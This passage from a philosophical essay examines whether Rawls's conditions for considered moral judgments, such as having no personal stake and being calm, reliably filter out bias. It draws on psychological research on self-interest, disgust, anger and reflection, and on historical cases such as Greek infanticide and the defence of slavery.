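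In *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, Edward (2022) replies without changing the condition. He grants that the woman has a strong interest in the judgment and is justified in believing it, but denies that she needs it to test principles of justice, because other judgments will lead her to the same principles.

He first illustrates this with murder. Suppose Jack has murdered five people, and someone looks for a principle that condemns three of the murders. A principle protecting every citizen's basic liberties condemns all five, so she loses nothing by overlooking the other two. Edward then lists three judgments about a university that wrongly fired people for reasons unconnected with their work: Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo. A principle that explains why these dismissals were wrong will also rule out discrimination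 by skin colour. A person of colour can therefore rely on these parallel cases, in which she has less at stake.

But more than one principle fits the parallel cases. One is that employers may dismiss people only for reasons that bear on the job. Another is that employers owe this protection only to white people and may treat everyone else as they please. If Sally, David and John-Peter are all white, both principles give the right verdict on all three. They differ only on how employers may treat people who aren't white, which is the question she has agreed to leave out. The first principle is simpler, but defenders of segregation had long explanations of why an exception was justified, and she may not use the judgment that most directly contradicts them.

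She could look for a parallel case that rules out the second principle, such as the dismissal of someone from a different racial minority. But the closer the case is to her own, the larger her stake in it. To know that the remaining judgments are enough, she also has to check that the principle they support covers colour, which means comparing it with the judgment she was supposed to ignore.

Edward also worries, in a footnote, that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they may need explicit rules to protect them from discrimination. We cannot tell from parallel judgments about tattoos whether they do, because people with tattoos do not have a comparable history. Edward thinks Rawls's philosophy is poorly suited to such historical sensitivity, and suggests that people who want it should perhaps try something else. This is a large concession, because the original objection was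 made from the position of such a group.

### Asking whether one would agree if unaffected

Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that Kelly and McGrath read Rawls uncharitably. On a fairer reading, a person must look at the judgment as neutrally as she can and consider whether she would still accept it if it did not affect her. The judgment would fail only if she endorsed it only because of her own interests. The judgment of the woman in the example would very likely pass.

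Many people whose judgments should fail a test for self-interest would pass it. Suppose a landlord believes that limits on rent are unjust. If he asks himself whether he would think so as a tenant, he will probably answer that he would, because property rights matter to everyone. He may be right, but he would give the same answer if his income had shaped the whole opinion. The word "exclusively" makes the test even easier to pass, since he needs only one further argument to show that his interest is not the only support for his view.

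The test can also count against people who are right. To imagine being unaffected, the woman has to imagine being white, or living in a society where colour makes no difference. In either case she would have missed experiences that taught her what it is like to be treated with less consideration, such as being followed around shops or being told that a flat has just been let. If she concludes that she would have felt less strongly, that may be only because she imagined knowing less. She cannot tell from the test whether the difference comes from removing her stake in the matter or from removing some of her evidence.

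In the end, Rechnitzer and Schmidt do not use this test as a filter, because they doubt that anyone can tell before inquiry whether a judgment rests purely on self-interest or will be supported by the person's other commitments. They would therefore admit the judgment and consider self-interest later, when deciding which judgments to adjust.

This is a better place for it, because by then the landlord has heard what tenants say. But he still has to estimate how far his income has influenced his opinion, and his income may bias that estimate too.

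### Whether people can detect their own interest

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed several experiments on self-interest and fairness. In the basic design, pairs of students read the same file from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one student to represent the motorcyclist and the other to represent the driver. Before the pair tried to agree on a settlement, each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded and wrote down what they thought was a fair amount. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate predictions, so students had a reason to be objective.

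Students representing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $14,500 higher, on average, than those representing the driver. Their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. The students had no history with the case and had acquired their interest in it only that day.

In a second experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen while the students were reading, as each side noticed and remembered the evidence that helped it. A filter that considers a person's stake only at the moment of judgment can miss bias formed earlier. A retired factory owner may have nothing left to gain from a verdict on strikes, but he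 formed his view of strikers while he still had a stake.

Telling students about the bias did not reduce it. Those who had read about it expected their opponents to be biased but apparently did not apply the lesson to themselves. But when the researchers explained the bias and then asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who had not done this.

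Babcock and Loewenstein also report evidence from real negotiations. They and a colleague asked experienced presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, a question that sounds purely factual. The districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more, on average, than those the boards named.

The laboratory results do not transfer directly to Kelly and McGrath's example. Participants were randomly assigned to sides in the lawsuit, so neither side knew more than the other, and any average difference between them had to come from the role. Outside the laboratory, the person with the most at stake often has the most firsthand knowledge. A tenant and a landlord may disagree about damp walls because the landlord is biased and the tenant is well informed.

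In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross studied whether people recognise such influences. Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. They rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American, and students in a further survey rated themselves as less prone than their classmates. Some of them may have been right, but most people in a group cannot be much less biased than its typical member.

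In another of their experiments, students compared themselves with their peers on various personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. They then read that people tend to do this, and judged how accurate their own ratings had been. Among those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only 24% said they might have rated themselves too highly.

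Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated the basic result in preregistered repeats of two of the original experiments, with 969 participants in total. People again rated themselves as clearly less biased than others. Unlike in the original experiments, they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, but this difference was smaller than the one for biases.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) traced the blind spot to the evidence people use. People check themselves for bias by looking inward for a biased motive, but they judge others by what they do. Looking inward doesn't reveal a bias that works without a person's awareness, so people sincerely report that they are objective. In one of their experiments, people who had first read about unconscious influences on judgment no longer claimed to be less biased than others. This is encouraging, although admitting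 to bias in general is much easier than finding it in a particular opinion.

*Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (2005), by Joyce Ehrlinger, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross, is closer to the dispute about victims. In its experiments, people tended to regard their own personal connection to an issue as a source of insight and an opponent's as a source of bias. A connection can be both, and the experiments do not show who was right in any dispute. They do suggest that if people may judge for themselves whose interest is disqualifying, they will mostly disqualify their opponents.

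A person who works through reflective equilibrium by herself has no opponent to point out her interests. She could use the exercise that worked in the lawsuit experiment and list the weaknesses in each judgment that would benefit her if others accepted it. This is easier than detecting a hidden motive, and it does not require a victim of discrimination to stay silent. But she will still miss weaknesses that nobody in her society has noticed.

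### Adam Smith on infanticide

A society can approve of a cruel practice even when most of its members gain little from it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Smith observes that almost all the states of ancient Greece allowed parents to abandon newborn infants to hunger or wild animals. He thought the practice had probably begun in times of extreme poverty, when a parent might be unable to keep both himself and the child alive. Long custom then kept later Greeks from seeing how terrible it was. Athenian parents of a richer age abandoned children for convenience, and nobody blamed them.

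Smith was most struck that Greek philosophers accepted the practice of abandoning newborn infants to die. Aristotle thought that magistrates should often encourage it, and Plato, whom Smith calls humane, nowhere condemned it. According to Smith, they defended it with "far-fetched considerations of public utility". Both men could have been calm and confident, with nothing to gain from the practice, and their neighbours would have agreed with them.

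Smith's account of moral judgment relies on an "impartial spectator". A person imagines how his conduct would look to someone with no part in the matter, and approves or disapproves accordingly. Sagar (2025) explains in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism* that people learn to do this only by growing up among others and taking in their reactions. Smith thought that someone raised in complete isolation could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face. This makes the infanticide case awkward for him, because an Athenian would have learned his imagined spectator's standards in Athens.

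Kidder (2021), in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, shows that the spectator can correct a person's judgment, but only by drawing on values that person already holds. Smith distinguished being praised from deserving praise, so a person must ask why others approve. Kidder imagines a woman whose criticism of a politician wins applause. When she puts herself in an admirer's place, she discovers that he applauds out of racism. Because she already rejects racism, his approval stops reassuring her.

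Kidder's other example is a supporter of slavery living on a Georgia plantation in 1800. He doubts his view and follows Smith's steps conscientiously, but most of the people whose feelings he consults share his background, and he finds it hardest to enter into the feelings of those who do not. His view then seems to him impartially confirmed. Smith could answer that a proper moral rule needs the agreement of mankind, not just of Georgians. Kidder replies that mankind never agrees completely, so somebody has to decide whose disagreement to discount, and calling on a further impartial spectator only repeats the problem.

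### Closed and open impartiality

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen draws on Smith to distinguish two kinds of impartiality. Impartiality is closed when people give equal regard to members of their own group and consult only them, and open when they must also consider how the matter looks to outsiders. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) note that Sen has traced his theory of justice to Smith's spectator since his 2002 article on this distinction.

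Sen regards Rawls's veil of ignorance as a closed procedure. According to openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice*, he objects that the veil removes people's vested interests but does not ensure that anyone scrutinises the values they share. A citizen who does not know whether he is a merchant or a labourer may still hold the belief, common to both groups, that a father decides whether a newborn lives.

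Whether he would also vote for infanticide depends on who is included. He has a strong reason to forbid it if he has to allow for the possibility of being the infant, but not if only adult citizens take part. Sen calls the omission of people whom a decision affects "exclusionary neglect", and he lists it separately from "parochialism", the failure to examine local values from outside. Athens could show both, since its adults might leave infants out of the calculation and never hear from anyone who thought that strange.

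Sen applies Smith's example to the present. He thinks distant perspectives bear on the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban, and equally on capital punishment in China and the United States. He also discusses a dispute on the US Supreme Court over whether judges should consider foreign opinion. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the majority cited foreign practice when it forbade executing people for crimes they had committed as minors, while Justice Antonin Scalia objected to giving foreigners' views such weight. Sen thinks judges should examine foreign arguments but need not adopt their conclusions.

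Riley's *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice* defends Rawls against several charges, including parochialism. A Rawlsian could reply to that charge that the veil is only one part of the theory, and that the whole theory has to survive wide reflective equilibrium, in which people consider rival arguments from anywhere. This answers the charge that Rawls's method is closed in principle to outside views, but it does not change the screening conditions of 1971, which a person can still satisfy alone.

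Opening the process to outsiders does not guarantee a better answer. By Smith's account, nearly all the Greek states permitted the exposure of infants, as did many poorer societies in his own day. An Athenian who carefully surveyed his neighbours would have been reassured that the practice was acceptable. Outsiders help when their mistakes differ from one's own, but a person immersed in a custom cannot easily know in advance which outsiders those are.

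Outsiders can also be wrong about local circumstances. Smith thought that a parent who threw down an infant while fleeing from an irresistible enemy "would surely be excusable", because keeping the child would only have meant dying with it. A comfortable outsider who condemned every case alike would have missed this. As Sagar explains, Smith also reasoned that Athenian philosophers could have seen that the old excuse no longer applied to them and condemned the practice by standards they already held. They did not strictly need a foreigner to do this, though a foreigner's surprise might have prompted someone to ask why the custom existed.

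Sagar does not think Smith escapes moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the standards of one's society. Smith tried to limit the problem by arguing that custom corrupts only "particular usages" and never a society's general style of conduct, since a society that was cruel in everything could not survive. Sagar answers that Athenian infanticide was connected with beliefs about the family, death and the duties of parents and citizens, so it was not a separate practice. This connection is especially worrying for reflective equilibrium, because an Athenian who tested his view of infanticide against his other convictions would have found that many of them supported it.

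### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

Screening keeps the impartial judgments people already make and discards the rest, whereas Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tried to produce impartial judgments. Their *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019) reports seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants. Participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. They then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not done the first step.

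In one dilemma, someone can push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing him but saving five others. Participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want done. Afterwards, they were more likely to approve of pushing the man in the ordinary version. This veil-of-ignorance exercise moved people in the same direction in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in a question about whether self-driving cars should protect their passengers or save the most lives. Further experiments indicated that the effect did not come merely from practice with probabilities, from having a first answer in mind, or from taking other people's perspectives in general.

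An obvious criticism of the equal-chances veil is that it almost determines the answer. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one in six chance if he is not, so she could prefer pushing him out of self-interest alone. The economist John Harsanyi had used equal chances to argue for utilitarianism. Partly for that reason, Rawls refused to give the people behind his veil any probabilities, and he arrived at principles that protect the worst-off. A researcher who chooses between the two veils has already largely chosen between the two theories, and using the equal-chances veil as a screening condition would bring back the circularity that Rawls wanted to avoid.

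The footbridge dilemma is also a poor test of whether the veil removes self-interest, since the participants had no personal stake in the outcome. People who refuse to push the man usually do so because they think it is wrong to use a person in that way, and a change in their answers shows only that the veil can weaken this conviction. The dilemma was invented to discuss whether the conviction is right, so weakening it is not necessarily an improvement.

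A later study fits the purpose better because its participants had a personal interest in the answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked younger and older people whether doctors with too few ventilators should give priority to younger patients, who have more years of life to gain, or treat whoever arrived first. In the ordinary version, older participants opposed priority for the young. Older participants who first imagined not knowing whether they would be younger or older favoured it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. The researchers ran the study with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276.

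That is good evidence that an exercise lasting a few minutes can counteract an interest people may not have noticed in themselves. But an older person might reject priority for the young because she believes every patient has an equal claim to treatment, and the veil changes her answer just as it changes the answer of someone who is only afraid of dying. She would do better to keep both the judgment she made as herself and the one she made behind the veil, and ask what explains the difference. She has a reason to distrust the first judgment if she can find no explanation except her age, and a reason to keep it if she finds a principle she would also defend on behalf of a younger stranger.

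## Calm and careful deliberation

Being calm, being informed and having reasoned at length are independent of one another. Suppose a head teacher learns that one pupil has hit another. She may be calm or furious, whether she has heard only about the blow or also knows that the second pupil had taunted the first for weeks. Even if she is calm and knows every relevant fact, she may decide on the spot instead of spending an evening asking herself what she would say if the pupils had changed places.

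Calm, information and longer reasoning each guard against a different mistake. Calm should keep a passing mood from changing the verdict, and information should keep the verdict from resting on a false or incomplete account of the case. Longer reasoning should bring up considerations the person missed at first and conflicts with their earlier judgments. Rawls's later conditions cover calm and, under "ability", information, but none of his lists sets a minimum amount of thought. On his account, a snap judgment can therefore count as considered if the person is calm and knows the facts.

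### Whether passing disgust distorts judgment

Psychologists studying how passing emotions affect moral judgment have focused most on disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that the effect of disgust is easier to isolate than that of anger, because disgust can come from something unrelated to the case, such as a smell. People usually get angry because they already think somebody has done wrong, so if angry people condemn more harshly, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the feeling or the thought is responsible.

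In the earliest published experiment of this kind, from 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained their word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues got a similar result with a foul-smelling novelty spray. They also tried a filthy work area, a revolting film scene and a writing exercise about a disgusting experience, but these affected only people who attend closely to their bodily sensations.

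In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave each of 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and asked them how wrong various acts were. Those who drank the tonic judged the acts more harshly than those who drank water, by 1.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If calm people were evenly divided over whether to condemn an act and their views followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share who condemn it from 50% to about 86%.

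Landy and Goodwin collected 51 disgust studies, 20 of them unpublished, with a total of 5,102 participants. The average effect on moral judgments was 0.11, which in the same example would raise the share from 50% to about 54%. It was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Among the published studies, the less precise ones tended to report larger effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results weren't published. When Landy and Goodwin applied a standard correction for such missing studies, the effect fell to −0.01. The correction relies on guesses about unseen results, and its margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a small effect is still possible.

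In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues report that eleven research teams later repeated the bitter drink experiment with 1,137 people. The participants read six stories, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and one about a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes. Their average ratings of wrongness differed only slightly between drinks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after sweet fruit punch.

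Among people in the replication who had not guessed what the experiment was about, the average was 72.4 after the bitter drink, 72.2 after the sweet drink and 67.9 after water. The difference between the bitter drink and water fits the original theory better than the replication's other results do, but the sweet drink had nearly the same effect, so disgust is an unlikely explanation. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any effect may come from drinking something with a flavour.

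A more recent review points the other way. In *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) combined 61 studies of passing disgust and found an average effect of 0.30, enough to move the share in the example from 50% to about 62%. They found no clear sign of publication bias in their overall set of studies, but they searched only for published work, and their list omits the eleven-team replication. They also counted outcomes that are not verdicts on a case, such as religiosity and attitudes towards other groups. The results varied greatly, with an average effect of 0.41 for disgusting tastes, smells and other sensations but almost zero for dirty surroundings.

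The true effect of mild disgust on moral verdicts is therefore probably small and may be zero. This does not settle how people judge in the states Rawls had in mind, since experimenters are not allowed to terrify participants as a mob or a house fire would. There is also less evidence on other emotions. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2013 experiment in which an irritating noise made people harsher about harm and unfairness, though not about violations of purity, such as food taboos. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2025), in *How the incidental emotions of anger and guilt influence our judgments*, put 204 men into an angry, guilty or neutral mood before they read a forensic report. The guilt the men felt at the time correlated with how severely they judged, but this does not establish that guilt changed anyone's verdict.

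If passing emotions distort judgment less than people suppose, the calm condition prevents fewer mistakes than Rawls expected. It still has little downside when someone can sleep on a question and answer it in the morning. The downside is greater if a sound judgment depends on the emotion and fades with it.

### What anger can reveal

Several feminist philosophers have argued that some sound judgments depend on emotion in this way. In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), Alison Jaggar called emotions "outlaw" when they conflict with what a society expects people to feel. Someone who gets angry at a racist joke while everyone else laughs has an outlaw emotion. Jaggar thought that such emotions are often the first sign that something is wrong with the accepted view, and that people in subordinate positions are especially likely to have them because existing arrangements harm them most.

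Naomi Scheman described a related case in *Anger and the Politics of Naming* (1980). A woman called Alice is sometimes depressed and snaps at her family, then feels guilty because she believes she has nothing to complain about. After she joins a women's discussion group, she comes to see these moods as anger and the anger as justified. Before that, on her calmer days, she would presumably have said that her life was fair.

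The argument against the calm condition needs four premises:

1. Some injustices are hard to notice or describe with the concepts that a society gives its members.
2. People who suffer such an injustice sometimes react with anger or distress before they can say what is wrong.
3. They react like this more often when there is an injustice than when there is none.
4. When they calm down, they may lose sight of what they had noticed.

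If all four are true, the calm condition wrongly excludes some judgments, and waiting does not fix this. The fourth premise matters most. Under Lenman's rule, a judgment counts if the person stands by it after calming down. This would admit most angry judgments after a short delay, but not Alice's. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reject the calm condition for the same reason, arguing that emotions can draw attention to things people overlook or repress when calm.

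Amia Srinivasan's defence of anger in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) is often cited alongside these, but it answers a somewhat different question. The paper begins with the 1965 Cambridge Union debate between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr. on whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. In reply to the common complaint that anger at racial injustice only makes matters worse, Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits a real moral violation, whether or not it does any good. Similarly, nobody thinks a widow's grief is mistaken because it won't bring her husband back.

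Aptness alone does not make anger useful as evidence. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, accepts Srinivasan's argument but points out that we need an independent theory of morality to tell which anger is apt. Someone who already knows that an injustice has occurred can conclude that her anger is apt, but she cannot infer the injustice from the aptness of her anger. But evidence need not meet so high a standard. A smoke alarm is a reason to check the kitchen even if toast sometimes sets it off. For anger to serve as this kind of evidence, only the third premise has to be true.

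Alice's case also fits awkwardly with Srinivasan's requirement, explained in Fakhoury's *Oppositional Anger* (2021), that anger is apt only if the person's own reason for it matches the fact that justifies it. Suppose Alice thinks she is angry about some unwashed plates, but what would justify her anger is that the whole household treats her time as free. By this requirement, her anger is not apt. Fakhoury rejects the requirement. The mismatch does little to weaken her anger as evidence, because a reaction can indicate a problem even when the person is wrong about its cause.

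### When anger misleads

In September 1957 a white crowd gathered outside Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, and screamed at Elizabeth Eckford, a fifteen-year-old who was about to become one of its first Black pupils. Many in the crowd must have felt seriously wronged. Their anger was as strong and sincere as any that Jaggar or Scheman describe, and they could not have known from the feeling itself that it was misplaced.

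Jaggar's idea of outlaw emotions helps here, because the crowd's anger was what many white people in that town expected one another to feel. Eckford's anger, if she felt any, went against the local rules. But suppose a segregationist moves twenty years later to a town where nearly everyone accepts mixed schools. His anger now conflicts with what his neighbours expect, so it has become an outlaw emotion without becoming any more accurate. Jaggar did not think every outlaw emotion is a good guide. She suggested that emotions are appropriate if they are characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or help to bring one about. That test would rule out the segregationist's anger, but only for someone who already has a fairly good idea of what such a society looks like, so Bertram's difficulty remains.

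The third premise is therefore true of some people's anger and false of others'. Anger probably tracks injustice best in people with long experience of the treatment in question, and worst in people who are starting to lose a privilege they are used to, but both groups feel wronged. The people in the crowd could have told these two kinds of anger apart by asking what their own was about. A Black parent could have pointed to particular facts, such as a better-equipped school that excluded her child because of his colour. The crowd's complaints depended on claims about Black children that an honest check would have refuted. This test works less well for someone like Alice, who cannot yet say what her anger is about. She could keep the judgment that something is unfair but give it little weight, and reconsider it after talking to people in a similar position.

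Even accurate anger may be a better guide to some questions than to others. Paytas (2022) notes that anger can show a loved one how much an insult hurt and can move people to fight injustice, but that it can also overwhelm people and impair their decisions. A worker who learns that her manager has underpaid her for years may be right that he cheated her but wrong to think, while angry, that she should smash his windscreen. A more precise version of the calm condition would accept her judgment that he wronged her, but would accept her judgment about what he deserves only once she has calmed down.

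Some philosophers want people to leave anger behind much sooner. Martha Nussbaum holds that anger has no value of its own and tends to make injustice worse, except for what she calls Transition-Anger, a forward-looking feeling closer to compassionate hope. *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse* (Roux 2025) draws on Srinivasan to argue that this demand is itself an injustice to people with good reason to be angry. Srinivasan calls it affective injustice, a term she and Law discuss in an interview and which covers cases where people have to choose between an apt emotional response and improving their situation. Requiring calm can force the same choice in public argument, if an angry speaker has to hide her anger before anyone will count what she says.

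People also disagree about who is calm. In the same interview, Srinivasan says that people often call angry women hysterical and see angry Black and brown people as aggressive. The condition is then likely to exclude more of their judgments than those of others who are equally upset. Someone working alone has a similar but smaller problem, because she may notice that an unwelcome new thought upsets her but not that a familiar one makes her comfortable.

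### Whether longer reasoning corrects a judgment

A calm person who decides quickly may still be wrong. The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* develop an argument for this from work by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Fast mental processes give up some accuracy for speed. They do well enough on everyday problems, but they will probably fail in some situations for which evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared people. If considered judgments come from such processes, reflective equilibrium will turn their mistakes into principles. Rawls could answer that a judgment about an unfamiliar problem does not count as considered, because the conditions for making it are not favourable. The notes reply that this would leave the method with only trivial judgments to work from.

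In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which philosophers read familiar moral puzzles affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The puzzles included runaway trolleys and drunk drivers who did or did not happen to kill someone. Slower thinking is the obvious remedy for such bias, and professional philosophers should be unusually good at it. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields.

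Half of the participants received instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond if someone described the case differently. They also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

Every participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar towards a single person. In the other, someone either pushes a man into its path or drops him there through a trapdoor. When the switch came first, 24% of participants rated pushing and switching as morally equal, compared with 45% when pushing came first. For the trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order effect was not reliably smaller among philosophers than among the other academics, and the instructions to reflect did not reduce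 it.

Reflection did change people's verdicts. Of those who received the instructions, 39% rated the two cases as equal, compared with 54% of the others. They apparently thought harder and saw more of a difference between killing with a switch and killing by hand or trapdoor, but the order of the cases still influenced them just as much. A person who notices that reflection has changed her mind may easily conclude that it has also removed the bias.

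Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a stronger effect from wording. They asked participants to choose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme was certain to save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description mentioned lives saved and 79% when it mentioned deaths. Since each person read a randomly assigned version, at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording. The difference was 40 points among the other academics, and again reflection did not reliably shrink it.

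One could defend the philosophers by saying that the two descriptions differ in substance, because "200 people will be saved" suggests at least 200, whereas "600 people will die" suggests at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster that participants read about. Instead, participants' answers to the second disaster moved towards the answers that people usually gave to the first. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects did no better.

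The order effect was also no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment. For the stability condition, this suggests that asking people whether their judgments are stable is a poor substitute for asking them the same question twice. Among specialists in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases as equal was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, a larger change than among the other philosophers. But that comparison included only 99 specialists, and the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

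A minute or two alone with a questionnaire is little reflection by a philosopher's standards. Someone applying reflective equilibrium may spend months on a question and discuss it with colleagues who read the cases in a different order. The researchers also chose puzzles on which educated people have conflicting inclinations, so a small influence could change the verdict. The results surprised them, and they admitted that they were still inclined to think sufficiently expert people would resist such influences.

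### Reasoning in defence of a verdict

A more troubling possibility is that reasoning often starts from the verdict. Haidt argued in 2001 that intuitions, including moral emotions, directly cause moral judgments, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify them. On his view, someone who feels a flash of revulsion at incest knows at once that it is wrong and then looks for arguments. The weak results on disgust count against the part of this view that treats passing emotion as a powerful cause, but a judgment can still come before the reasons for it even when disgust didn't cause it.

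Schwitzgebel and Cushman provide better evidence on this point because they also asked about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who judged the switch case before the pushing case endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged them in the reverse order. Reading the switch case first had made them more likely to see a difference between the cases, which the doctrine explains. Many of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that were produced by the order of the cases.

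The 2015 study did not reproduce that result, but it found a similar one for a different principle. Participants said whether harming one person face to face to help several others is better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said face to face was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing. The other academics showed no clear shift on this question. Training in philosophy may make people more careful to keep their principles consistent with their verdicts. That is normally a virtue, but here it may have let an arbitrary example influence their principles as well.

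Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium fit principles to judgments in this way, so they may find a bias harder to discover once a respectable principle supports the biased judgment.

Reasoning can also change a verdict for what looks like a good reason. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012) with a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex and use contraception. Participants read either a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong or a stronger one, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so does not apply when there is no risk of pregnancy. The stronger argument led to more lenient judgments among participants who had to think for two minutes before answering, but the quality of the argument made no clear difference among those who answered immediately.

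Landy and Goodwin cite another study supporting the same view, in which people read dilemmas where someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do the least harm than on whether they felt more disgust or sympathy. This is encouraging, although people could have reached a verdict first and then adjusted their beliefs about harm to fit it.

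A single experiment about one unusual story is weak evidence about reflection in general, and it did not show that the more lenient verdict was correct. Still, it differs from the philosophers' task in a way that may explain the different results. Paxton and colleagues gave participants a new argument and time to consider it, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave participants time but left them to find their own arguments. Extra time may help mainly when people have something unfamiliar to think about. The condition would then be more useful if it required a person to consider the best argument against her judgment, preferably in the words of someone who believes it, rather than to think for a certain length of time.

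### Prejudice in a calm person

Waiting for an emotion to pass doesn't remove a lasting tendency to feel it. Some people are more easily disgusted than others all their lives, and psychologists measure this sensitivity with questionnaires that people normally fill in when they aren't feeling disgusted. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between this sensitivity and moral condemnation. Salvo and colleagues found a larger effect for lasting sensitivity (0.54) than for passing disgust (0.30). Their 0.54 converts to a correlation of about 0.26, close to Donner's figure.

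These correlations do not prove that sensitivity to disgust makes people harsher. Landy and Goodwin point out that causation could run the other way, since people who judge others severely may pay more attention to bad smells and dirty habits. Political conservatism could also contribute to both sensitivity and harshness. *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, an article in Emotion Researcher, warns against assuming that a passing emotion works in the same way as a lasting trait. The large correlation with the trait therefore does not support the experiments with bitter drinks.

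For the calm condition, the direction of causation matters less than the fact that people who are not upset still make the harsher judgments. Suppose a man has found gay couples repulsive since childhood. He may feel no revulsion when he explains why they should not adopt children, because he has held the view for so long that it no longer disturbs him, and he will give the same answer tomorrow. His neighbour, who has just begun to doubt the same view, may lose sleep and quarrel with her family over it. Under the calm condition, his judgment counts immediately, while hers is excluded until she is calm.

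Calm can remove the effect of poor sleep, a sudden fright or an unrelated quarrel, but not a prejudice that a person has grown used to. A shared bias is especially easy to get used to because nobody nearby objects. Defenders of slavery, for example, could write about it calmly. More time to reason would have helped them only if they had used it to examine their existing beliefs, and they could equally have used it to extend their defence of slavery.

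## Testing the conditions on the defence of slavery

The debate over slavery in the United States is a good test of the screening conditions because nearly everyone now agrees which side was right, and both sides left long explanations of their views. A defence of slavery that passes a condition is a false admission, and a condemnation that fails one is a false exclusion. The people tested here mostly wrote or spoke for the public, so they may sound calmer and more certain than they felt.

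### Slaveholders who defended slavery

In August 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia that killed more than fifty white people. The following winter the state legislature debated whether to end slavery. Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, argued in his *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (1832) that Virginia could not afford abolition. He valued the state's enslaved people at about $94 million, close to a third of its wealth, and claimed that nobody on earth was merrier than an American slave.

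Dew came from a slaveholding family, so the condition about personal gain excludes him. The condition of calm does not, and Dew appealed to something like it himself. He complained that the legislators had taken up emancipation at a time when fear had almost banished reason. Many of them were indeed afraid, and some wanted to end slavery mainly because they dreaded another revolt. Requiring calm would therefore have excluded their judgment against slavery but not his defence of it.

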